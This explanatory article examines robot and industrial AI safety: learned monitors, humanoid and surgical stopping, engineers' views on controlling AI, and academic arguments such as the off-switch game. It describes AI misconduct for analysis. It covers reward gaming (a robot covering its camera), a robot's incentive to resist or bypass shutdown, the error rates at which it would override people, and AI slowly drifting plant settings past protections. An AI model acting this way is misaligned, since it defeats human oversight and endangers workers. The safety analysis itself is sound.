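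The engineers trained the network in simulation, with moving boxes in place of people, and on less than eight minutes of real recordings of the station with nobody there, so none of the training data showed a real person. They added the recordings because the network had been detecting obstacles in empty space.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the monitor made production take 9% longer than it would have without any slowing or stopping. A conventional rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 centimetres of the table would have made production take 23% longer. But they do not report how often the network missed someone, so readers cannot tell whether the time saved came from fewer false alarms, missed people, or both. They describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

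They also calculated how hard the arms could hit someone. At the reduced speed, the more energetic arm carries at most 0.295 joules. This is below the limits they used for the hand (0.49 joules) and the chest (1.60 joules), but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11 joules). They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work 0.9 to 1.2 metres above the floor, although a crouching worker's head could be at that height.

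The calculation also assumes that the monitor has already slowed the arm. Energy rises with the square of speed, so at full speed the same arm would carry about 0.6 joules, above the limit for the hand. If the network misses a hand, both protections are weaker. The limits cover only blunt contact, and one of the arms holds a hot soldering iron.

### What hours without an injury can show

Kim and colleagues report no injuries. To see how much this says about safety, suppose that harmful events happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

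λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

For 5.17 hours, the limit is 0.58 harmful events per hour. A robot that injured someone every 1.75 hours on average would have about a one in 20 chance of completing the trial without an injury. The Neuromeka station is very probably much safer than that, judging by its arms' low energy and built-in collision detection, but a five-hour trial is too short to show it.

Engineers would need 30 million hours without a harmful event to show a rate below one in 10 million per hour, the limit on dangerous failures for performance level e. A thousand robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours. Engineers could not make important changes to the software during that time, whereas Neuromeka changed its software after a single trial.

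There would also be nobody within the robot's reach for most of those hours. An operator came to load or unload the Neuromeka station every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 21 to 26 times during the trial. Even after 26 visits without injury, the chance of harm on each visit could be as high as 11%.

Engineers learn more from a short trial if they record events that are less serious than injuries but much more common. At this station, they could film every approach, measure when the arms began to slow and how close they came to the person, and check whether the network detected the person.

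Engineers can also cause rare faults on purpose. After the production run, Kim and colleagues added detectors for eight kinds of production problem and tested each one by creating that problem. The detector for failed soldering detected only 78% of these failures. The production run could not have revealed this weakness because the soldering never failed that way in those five hours. Similar tests of the safety monitor could use a dummy that crouches beside the table or reaches in from behind a rack.

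### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Neuromeka's arms stand on a fixed base, so they can stop without falling over. A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Imagine it as a weight 0.7 metres above the ankles on stiff legs. Its lean θ then follows the equation

θ″ = (g/h) × θ

where θ″ is the acceleration of the lean, g is gravity and h is the height of the weight. The further the robot leans, the faster it tips. Without correction, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 21 degrees in one second. A real robot would probably collapse sooner, because its knees would also give way when the power went off.

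Safety engineers normally assume that a machine without power is harmless. This assumption fails for a humanoid robot because its safe state is a balanced standstill, which it can hold only while its motors, sensors and balancing software all work. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the "fail-passive gap".

In one study, a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, carried a one-inch cube between two workstations. A conveyor partly enclosed its 3-by-1.5-metre workspace, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio. A program on the robot's computer received the command and made the walking software halt the robot and keep it balanced. The robot could not move again until a person had confirmed that it was safe.

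The researchers used this setup to find out which part of the stop function engineers cannot yet certify. They built everything outside the robot from certified components and compared the stop function with the Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, in which two contactors cut the power. The humanoid's chain is similar as far as the safety controller, but instead of the contactors it has a radio link, an ordinary computer with no safety rating, and the manufacturer's balancing software. The part that engineers cannot yet certify is on the robot's side, because nobody has established how often the computer or the balancing software fails dangerously.

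The table shows how long each step of the stop takes.

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 |
| Radio link carries the command | 30–39 |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

The researchers' worst case is about 1.1 seconds, the sum of the longest times. The steps on the robot account for 91% of it, so faster sensors or radio would make little difference. Most of the delay is in the part that engineers cannot certify.

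The radio link can also fail completely. The robot is designed to stop if it receives no valid message for 192 milliseconds. The researchers interrupted the connection in four ways, including switching off the access point and disconnecting an antenna, and tested each way three times. The robot reached a balanced standstill in all 12 tests, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

The slowest of these stops took longer than the stated worst case of 1.1 seconds, probably because that figure includes only the normal radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the full delay of 192 milliseconds, the total is about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds. Both distances are longer than the shorter side of the robot's workspace, even without counting the robot's own movement.

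Twelve successful stops are also too few to show that the robot rarely falls, because its true fall rate could still be as high as 22%. The researchers planned further tests in which someone crosses the light curtain or presses the emergency stop while the robot is walking or handling the cube. They have not yet published reliability results or a full set of stopping distances for those tests.

Stopping time depends on where the robot is in its stride. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one with a foot in the air usually has to put that foot down in the right place first. In the simple model above, a robot moving at 1 metre a second has to place its foot about 27 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. Braking too hard can make the robot fall. Engineers therefore have to design for the slowest safe stop rather than the average one.

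Ding and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the complete humanoid system meets the highest performance level. They give no failure probability for the robot's side and have not yet calculated one for the sensors and controller in this installation. The robot had a laser sensor that could stop it near obstacles, but they left it out of the safety case because they had not established its reliability or its independence from other parts. Neuromeka's learned monitor would not count toward a safety case by the same standard.

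For now, they recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and providing physical protection in case it falls. Certifying the computer that receives the stop command would help, but engineers would still need evidence about the balancing software.

### Stopping inside a patient

Brakes can usually hold a surgical robot's arms still, even when the power is off. But the patient keeps breathing, so tissue may move against the locked instrument. If the instrument is holding a blood vessel closed, opening its jaws could cause bleeding. Withdrawing the instrument requires working motors and reliable information about what the jaws are holding, because pulling back could tear any tissue still in their grip.

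Designers have to decide for each step of an operation whether the robot should hold, release or withdraw when it stops, much as the best way for a humanoid to stop depends on which foot is on the ground. With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon can often make this decision. An autonomous robot's software has to make it or hand control to a surgeon in time.

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known recent experiment in autonomous surgery. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested a robot on part of a gallbladder removal, in which it had to place clips on a duct and an artery and cut each one between the clips. The robot used two models trained on demonstrations by people. One used camera images to choose the next step and expressed it as a short instruction in ordinary language. The other turned the instruction into movements. If a movement went wrong, the first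 model could issue a correction, such as moving the gripper to one side.

Without human help, the robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders that had been removed from pigs before the experiment. This is strong evidence that a learned controller can carry out a long sequence of delicate movements and recover from some of its own mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. After only eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. Tissue outside the body also does not move with breathing or bleed, so the experiment could not show how the robot would deal with a torn artery.

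Researchers running a safety trial would need to list harmful events in advance, such as a cut in the wrong duct, and record every time a surgeon had to intervene. To show with 95% confidence that harmful events happen in fewer than 1% of operations, they would need about 300 operations without one. A trial with living patients would also need a comparison group operated on by surgeons.

### General-purpose robot models

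Each of Neuromeka's networks does one job. Other developers are building robot foundation models, which are trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to many tasks and machines. Kim and colleagues adapted one of these, π0.5, to their soldering station with the same amount of data. In 150 attempts at inserting a cable, π0.5 succeeded less often than the hand-written controllers they tested, while their own network succeeded more than 99% of the time. The test conditions favoured a specialised design, because the task needed great precision and there was little data. Neuromeka's staff also ran the comparison themselves.

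*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a broader assessment by researchers at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, rated 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, speed and ease of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, which the researchers checked against those of experts.

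Google DeepMind has since reported better results from a factory. In November 2026 it announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid running the model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success. The article does not give the number of attempts or define success. If the 96% applies to each bracket and the errors are independent, only about two-thirds of trays with ten brackets would have no errors.

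UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* quotes a DeepMind director as saying that the remaining errors, the last 4%, will be difficult to eliminate. The model also runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay, so a protective stop should run on or near the robot.

DeepMind's tests near people are more relevant to safety than the 96%. Infobae reports that a method for checking the robot's reasoning as it acts increased the rate of safely completed tasks by 43% when people were nearby. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most 70% before the improvement. Some of the other attempts may have been harmless, because a robot that stops before finishing a task also lowers the rate. To judge the risk, engineers would need separate figures for unfinished tasks, close approaches and collisions.

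General-purpose language models can also control robots, though not yet every part of them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, the type of robot in the Siemens study. The models had five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks, could keep their notes and code, and then had to do each task in ten new scenes. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the nine models, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

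Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did extremely well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and moving around a warehouse. If it succeeded in all ten attempts at each of these four tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 attempts. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine.

A separate controller kept the simulated robot balanced, so the test gives little evidence about whether a language model could stop a humanoid without making it fall. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but do much better when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. An engineer assessing such a robot would therefore have to examine the movement controller separately, whichever language model gives it instructions.

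### Task success and safety

A robot may fail to load the laundry without harming anyone, or fill every tray correctly but hit a worker on the way. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile. The seven included GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest success rate. Engineers need to count broken dishes separately from unfinished tasks, because a robot can put a dish in the right place and still damage it.

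Sometimes an action is dangerous only because of who is involved. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the roboticist Anirudha Majumdar gives the example of a robot asked for a knife. Handing it over could be right if an adult asks and wrong if a child does. A test that checks only whether the person received the knife would count both as successes. Misleading instructions can also cause robots controlled by language models to act unsafely.

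Small changes outside the model can also affect the results. Laurente-Ticong describes another experiment, in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled physical robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software. After changes to that software, the same model succeeded in all ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Faster arms can hit harder and leave people less time to move away, so engineers would have to repeat the safety tests after such a change even though the model had not been retrained.

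Trials can also miss conditions that robots meet later. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* collects examples from robot companies. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet. Fetch Robotics assumed in its simulations that warehouse workers would always go to the nearest robot, but they did not always do so. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position. Even a long trial with new robots would not have found that fault.

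## What automation and control engineers have said about AI

Engineers who design and run automated plants have also used trade columns, conference talks and position papers to discuss where AI control may lead. Many of them work with refineries, chemical plants or nuclear facilities rather than robots, so they worry more about explosions than crushed hands. Their arguments still apply to a robot arm, because they concern what a controller may do and what can stop it.

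No representative survey of control engineers' views on AI risk appears to exist. These publications explain what some experienced engineers think and why, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

### Surveys of engineers

The closest substitute for a survey of automation and control engineers is a poll from about 2024 by the Institution of Mechanical Engineers and its magazine, *Professional Engineering*. *The Promise and Peril of AI* reports answers from 125 of the magazine's readers. About 61% felt positive about AI in engineering, but 54% were not comfortable with AI making critical decisions in engineering projects, and nearly 70% wanted heavy regulation.

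The magazine also reports that two-thirds of respondents named reduced human oversight as their main concern, but half chose cybersecurity and 47% chose bias, so people could evidently pick several concerns. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, and few of them may have been control engineers. Even a random sample of 125 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The published results include no question about AI escaping control, although one respondent warned that careless adoption could prove "terminal for humanity in its present form".

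Other surveys have mostly been about business. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) covers more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries and focuses on how firms adopt AI. Cisco sells network equipment to such firms. The *AI & ML* page of the trade magazine Control lists an October 2026 article about a survey, but its headline is about the value control engineers get from AI. A September item on "fears & benefits" was a quiz rather than a survey.

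### Béla Lipták's control loop

Béla Lipták, a control consultant who edits a handbook for instrument and automation engineers, has written about AI as a control problem since at least 2016. In *Is artificial intelligence dangerous?*, Lipták (2016) admits that he is in "uncharted territory". He points out that automation engineers have built machines with enormous memory and speed that can build and drive cars and perhaps invent better ones. He asks why these machines could not also design smarter robots and improve their own software until they surpassed people. Because such machines would have no conscience, he wants automation engineers to deal with the risks before releasing the machines.

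Lipták mostly asks questions here rather than proving anything. He gives no evidence that a machine able to design a better car would gain the different ability to improve its own software. But the idea is no longer unusual in his profession. In November 2025, the International Society of Automation wrote in *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* that all-purpose AI "may be only a few years away".

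In his 2019 column for Control Global, Lipták describes a robot as a multivariable controller, which reads many measurements and adjusts many motors at once, much as a refinery controller adjusts valves. He concludes that everything engineers have learned about industrial control also applies to robots. His conclusion is true of the feedback loop, but engineers wrote the rules for conventional refinery controllers and can check them, so experience with those controllers is of little help in predicting how a large trained network will behave.

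Lipták then applies the same idea to society. He treats AI development as the process, humanity as the controller, and workforce education as the manipulated variable, the quantity a controller adjusts to reach its goal. The table compares this with a loop that keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature.

| Part of the loop | Chemical reactor | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Temperature controller | Humanity |
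| Setpoint (the goal) | 80 °C | No clear goal yet |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Not specified |
| Manipulated variable | Opening of the cooling valve | Education of the workforce |
| Time to take effect | Minutes | Years |

In *Can we control artificial intelligence?*, a 2020 column for Control Global, Lipták calls AI development an out-of-control process without a clearly defined goal, which control engineers would call a setpoint. He adds that developers want different things. In a factory, two controllers with different setpoints for the same valve would work against each other, and humanity has many more than two different goals.

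An equally serious problem is that there is no agreed way to measure how close AI is to escaping control. Lipták wants education both to prevent unemployment and to steer AI, and governments measure unemployment every month. To steer AI, they could count accidents or check how many machines have a working override, but accident counts come only after people have been hurt.

Education is also slow. If a government needs two years to set up new courses and students need four years to finish them, a correction takes effect six years after someone notices the error. If the process doubles every year, it will have grown 64-fold by then.

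Control theory sets a limit for such cases. Take a process that grows at a rate a, in proportion to its size, and a simple controller whose correction is proportional to the error but arrives after a delay θ. The controller can stabilise the process only if

a × θ < 1

For a process that doubles every year, the growth rate a is about 0.69, so the delay must be under about 1.4 years. A six-year delay is more than four times that limit. AI development does not follow such a simple equation, and a controller that predicts well can tolerate a longer delay. But Lipták wrote in *AI's impact will depend on how we control it* (Control Global, 2018) that people cannot foresee the consequences of AI, which rules out good prediction.

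In the same column he argued that people must control an accelerating process as soon as it begins, and that education alone cannot do that. Faster measures would be requiring approval before an AI system is used, or installing a switch that cuts its power.

The 2018 column also proposes a cascade, in which one controller sets the target for another. In a reactor, a temperature controller might set the target for coolant flow, while a faster controller adjusts the valve to deliver it. Lipták wants people to be the master (outer) controller and robots the slave (inner) controller. This suits their speeds, because the inner controller in a cascade should be the faster one. However, the arrangement works only if the inner controller follows the target it receives and the outer one can measure the result.

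Lipták's call for human overrides is more convincing than his analogy with education, because an emergency stop acts within about a second on something people can see. His descriptions of AI are less consistent, since in 2016 he imagined machines that improve themselves, but in 2020 he compared AI to a knife, which does only what its user wants. AI of either kind would need rules for its users, but a self-improving machine would also need limits it cannot remove.

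His more recent book, *Controlling the Future*, covers climate change as well as AI. According to Control Global's *Processing the human footprint’s impact* (2024), the book still insists on human oversight but relies on financial incentives to change people's behaviour. Prices can change much faster than a generation can be educated, although the review does not explain how they would steer AI.

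### Protection that does not depend on the cause

Process-safety engineers, who try to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, are less concerned with whether AI has a conscience. Sinclair Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, sets out their position in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026). He argues that a runaway chemical reaction can develop in the same way whether an operator, a software defect, an attacker or an AI system started it. He concludes that engineers should assume any controller will eventually be wrong and ask whether independent protection can contain the result.

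Suppose something upsets a reactor once in ten years. An automatic trip should then shut off the feed, and if pressure still rises, a mechanical relief valve should open. If each fails once in 100 times, independently of the other, the reactor bursts about once in 100,000 years:

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

This calculation does not include the cause of the upset. But if that cause also disables the trip every time, only the relief valve is left, and the rate rises to once in 1,000 years. The cause of a failure matters less only as long as it cannot affect the protection. Koelemij therefore wants AI to have no power to change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

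He also warns about failures that look like normal operation. A manipulated AI system could move setpoints a little at a time, delay maintenance and lower the priority of alarms. Each change might seem reasonable, but together they could bring the plant close to a dangerous state. A trip at a fixed pressure still works if nobody has relied on the AI to maintain the trip.

Koelemij argues that the main danger comes from what an AI system is authorized to do, rather than what it is capable of. An AI system that understands a reactor may be harmless if it cannot adjust the reactor. This rule is useful to designers because they can list the valves and settings that a controller can change. It is less reliable if the AI can gain influence that nobody gave it, for example by finding a route through the network or persuading an operator. Koelemij acknowledges part of this problem when he notes that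 advice can affect what operators do.

Gary Rathwell, an engineer with more than 40 years of experience in industrial projects, describes a case where cutting the power would have been the wrong safeguard. His undated paper, *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, appears on a website named after PERA, a method for planning plants and their control systems. Around 1980, engineers introduced digital control for a high-pressure polyethylene reactor. If the controls failed, an operator could not react fast enough to prevent a violent release of gas. A kill switch would probably have destroyed the compressor building and killed everyone inside. So the engineers programmed fast automatic sequences that recognised the state of the plant and ramped it down, held it steady or resumed circulation.

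Rathwell concludes that government regulation of AI in plants is impractical and unnecessary, because engineers have spent 50 years safely introducing technology that most plant staff did not fully understand. His examples are projects he led, and all of them end with a solution, so they cannot show how often such projects fail. He also calls for staff training under "existing and new standards and regulations", which seems inconsistent with his opposition to regulation.

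Rathwell is more cautious about AI that can improve itself. He writes that AI applications are gaining this ability and may "improve" a plant in ways nobody intended. His earlier examples are less reassuring here because the engineers in them knew what their control software was supposed to do.

### A slow model behind a fixed safety layer

On July 17, 2026, engineers from the nuclear technology company Transmutex presented a design that puts this separation into practice. *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026) draws on work at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, and at nuclear fuel facilities. The design is for machines such as particle accelerators and reactors, where a wrong command can be physically dangerous.

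The learned model proposes an action, such as a change to a magnet in an accelerator, and a simulator predicts the effect before the system submits the proposal. A separate safety layer with fixed, deterministic rules must then approve the action, and only this layer can enforce safety. The model also acts much more slowly than the machine can react, which leaves time to observe the result of one change before the next.

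Acting slowly does not prevent the gradual drift that Koelemij describes. If a model raises a setting by 0.5% a minute, the setting is 35% higher after an hour. The safety layer therefore has to check the setting itself as well as the size of each change, and it needs a measurable limit to enforce, like the safety filters described earlier. The simulation is a weaker safeguard because it will predict that a bad action is safe if it contains the same errors about the machine as the model.

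Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze would let the system move from giving advice to acting under supervision, and then to acting autonomously, as evidence accumulates. Their conference abstract gives neither failure rates nor the amount of evidence each step requires. It describes experience of "deploying and pitching" AI control, so some facilities they mention may not use it.

Brian Neve gives a simpler reason for the fixed layer in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, an undated article in The Chemical Engineer. He argues that AI predicts the most likely answer, whereas a safety shutdown has to be certain. This contrast is a little misleading, since a frozen network can also be deterministic and ordinary shutdown equipment can fail. In practice, engineers can test a simple pressure limit much more thoroughly than a network, as they can with a robot's stop function.

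Industry has moved quickly towards giving AI more authority. In July 2024, Control Global's *AI in Industrial Operations* described the field as "still a long way from surrendering control of operations to AI". By August 2026, Ford's *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* was reporting a pilot at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, where an AI agent had found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight from operators.

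Russ Ford works for Honeywell, which ran the pilot with Borouge and sells such systems. He does not say how many situations the agent handled or how often it was wrong. The pilot shows that a company has let AI act on a live plant, but not that doing so is safe. Ford wants clear limits on what AI may do, and writes that existing safety systems must remain dependable.

### Plant faults and AI interventions

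Many of these designs still rely on an operator to notice that something is wrong. Daryl Wheatley, an electrical engineer who specialises in safety-related control systems, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management* (September 2025) that this will become harder. He expects operators to struggle to tell changes in the process from changes made by AI. He also expects regulators to keep people as the final decision-makers in an emergency.

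Suppose a reactor's cooling system slowly clogs over several weeks. The AI compensates by opening the coolant valve from 50% to 95%, so the temperature stays normal and the operator sees nothing unusual. Once the valve is fully open, the AI can't compensate any further. The temperature starts to rise, and the operator has a few minutes to understand the fault.

An ordinary feedback controller can hide a fault in the same way, but its operator can learn to watch one valve, while an AI system might adjust 20 things at once for reasons nobody can easily follow. PERA recommends that AI agents at least tell the operator afterwards what they did and why. That would help with a slow fault if the explanation were correct, but it could come too late in a fast one.

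Operators may also trust AI too much. Neve describes a plant where AI recommended replacing a temperature sensor, although the cause was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the same fault, and a furnace fire followed. He blames the "lazy engineer" who accepts such advice without checking it. But he does not name the plant, and people also misdiagnosed faults before AI.

Neve believes AI could also prevent accidents. In 2005, a distillation tower at the Texas City refinery overfilled, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. He argues that software comparing the flows in and out could have detected that the level indicators were wrong. This is plausible, although a person or an automatic trip would still have had to act on the warning.

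Some engineers fear a longer-term loss of skill. Neve worries that senior control engineers will retire before anyone records what they know, and several respondents to the mechanical engineers' poll expected AI to erode engineering knowledge. The problem predates today's AI. Rathwell recalls that in the 1990s, operators of a urea reactor often did not understand the actions of an expert system, a program built from rules supplied by the best operators. The reactor's operators still had conventional alarms and written procedures to guide them in an emergency.

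None of these engineers measured operators' skills before and after AI arrived. A plant could test for an effect by simulating the same unexpected faults for operators who had worked with AI for a year and operators who had not. The result would matter for safety calculations, because engineers cannot count the operator as an independent layer of protection if AI both causes an upset and leaves the operator less able to recognise it.

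Government agencies now take over-reliance on AI seriously. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the agencies ask companies to train staff to interpret AI's output and troubleshoot its errors.

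### Roboticists who put present-day failures first

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, has argued for more than a decade that fears of superintelligence distract from other dangers. Winfield (2014) called this "privileging the hypothesis", or giving an idea more attention than the evidence for it deserves. He compared it to discussing how faster-than-light travel could be misused until people want to ban research on it. In Prospect's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), he denied that AI was an existential threat and pointed instead to the "rather unintelligent AI" that was already deciding loan applications.

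Winfield's experiments show how a robot can fail without any hostile intention. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes a small robot that simulated the consequences of about 30 possible actions every half second. Its task was to keep a second robot, which stood in for a person, out of a danger zone, and it succeeded in every run. When the researchers added a third robot that was also heading for danger, the rescuer often kept changing its decision. In one run it saved neither, although it could easily have reached one of them.

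In a talk in June 2025, Winfield again said that AI itself was no existential threat and that he feared human stupidity much more. He listed present harms, including energy use, badly paid data work and criminal uses of AI. These harms are real, but they don't show what more capable systems will do. The comparison with faster-than-light travel has also become less convincing, because nobody has made progress towards such travel since 2014, whereas AI has improved greatly and now controls robots and parts of industrial plants.

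Other researchers have since documented present-day failures in robots controlled by language models. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, reports that models overwhelmingly approved a command in tests for a robot to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several also considered it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife. In King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, one of the researchers calls for routine risk assessments before AI is used in robots. Limiting a robot's speed would not prevent such harms, nor would it stop a hospital robot from handing a nurse the wrong drug.

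Some survey evidence suggests that AI researchers also put nearer-term problems first. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Some of the other 97% may also take that danger seriously but worry more about another. The figure does not describe control engineers.

Daniel Wolpert, an engineering professor who studies movement and robots, did not share Winfield's view. In *We ask the experts*, an undated University of Cambridge interview from the early days of its centre for existential risk, he called it reasonable to worry that robots might one day surpass human intelligence and design better robots. He expected the benefits of robotics to outweigh its misuse in the near future, and thought creative intelligence close to a human's was unlikely within 50 years. He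 noted that no machine at the time could recognise objects or speech as reliably and flexibly as a person. Machines have since become far better at both, so his timescale now looks too long, but his concern did not depend on an early date.

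## How engineering safety compares with academic AI safety arguments

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues also use an ordinary robot, one that cleans an office, to explain how AI can cause accidents. They thought debates about superintelligent machines had become needlessly speculative, so they looked for practical problems that researchers could already study in experiments. They define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system did something harmful and unexpected, which would also cover the Therac-25.

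### A robot that cleans an office

The imaginary robot learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. The table matches four of the paper's problems with their closest counterparts in engineering.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Engineering counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Hazard analysis, limits on force and speed |
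| Reward gaming | Cover its camera so that it sees no mess | A bypassed guard, or a sensor that measures the wrong thing |
| Unsafe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Simulation, tests at low speed, safety filters |
| Distribution shift | Use its office methods on a factory floor | Validation for one specified use and place |

The side-effects problem arises because a robot rewarded only for moving a box is not penalised for breaking a vase in its path. Designers can subtract points for a broken vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Engineers who analyse a fenced robot cell have an easier job because they decide what goes inside it.

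Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings. In the simplest version, the robot loses more points the further the room is from its original state. Such a robot would also resist changes made by people, for example by putting back a chair that someone had just moved. A better version compares the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing. But they point out that suddenly doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Designers of humanoid robots have the same difficulty choosing a safe state, because humanoids can fall when switched off.

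Reward gaming is harder to match with a concept from engineering safety. Suppose a cleaning robot loses one point a minute for every mess it can see, and cleaning each mess takes a minute. With ten messes, it loses ten points in the first minute, nine in the second and 55 in total. If it covers its camera, it loses none. If the robot ever tries this during training, the training process will favour it.

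Engineers guard against a faulty sensor by adding a second, independent one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" similarly suggests combining several rewards, but warns that one bad behaviour might still satisfy them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Training differs from hardware wear because it tries many behaviours and keeps whatever scores well. It tends to find the gaps that the checks leave open, so a low error rate measured beforehand may not last. The closest match in a factory is a worker who climbs over a safety fence to save time.

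Unsafe exploration has a better counterpart in engineering. A backup controller like the one Bastani designed can let a robot experiment while keeping it out of dangerous states, as long as engineers have described those states. If they have described only collisions with walls and people, the controller would not prevent the robot from putting a wet mop in an outlet.

Distribution shift is the closest match, because the vision model that misses crouching workers is an example of it. But a manufacturer can specify a maximum load or temperature for a conventional machine and check it with a sensor, whereas no comparable instrument reliably measures whether a new scene resembles the training images in the ways that matter. Amodei and colleagues worry most about silent errors, in which the robot acts wrongly without any sign that it can't handle the situation.

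"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses a fifth problem, that good supervision takes a lot of people's time. A cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and nobody wants to answer a question about every object. Factories make a similar compromise when they inspect only a sample of their products.

### The off-switch game

A robot can have all of these faults and still stop when someone presses the button. The shutdown problem concerns a robot that has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disputes the claim that a machine would resist only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would still have a reason to stay on because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

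*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turns this argument into a small mathematical model. The robot in the model can act at once and bypass human oversight, propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. It aims to do what is best for the person but is not sure what that is.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

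0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

A perfect human would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot gains two points by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

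People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

When e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, this falls below 7 and the robot expects to serve the person better by ignoring them. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

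The limit depends heavily on the probability the robot assigns to the action being good. The table varies only this probability and keeps the values at +10 and −20.

| Belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

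A very confident robot thus has a reason to override even a careful person, and its confidence may be misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that learns from a human who communicates preferences imperfectly. It proves that if the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty does not guarantee deference, however, as the table shows.

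In the original example, most of the loss from human error comes from stopping good actions, which accounts for 9 of the 11 points in 9 − 11e. The robot's incentive resembles that of a worker who disables a light curtain because it keeps stopping the line for no reason.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also looked at a more realistic kind of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the person wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 2% of the time, deferring is worth about 7.9, so the robot still defers.

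The game shows what a robot would gain under certain assumptions, but it does not measure how often real robots resist being switched off. The robot in the game compares expected values and represents a way to bypass the human, while a network that turns camera images into motor speeds may do neither. The game is a better model of a planning system, particularly one that can reason about its own supervision.

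### A stop that ignores the robot's preferences

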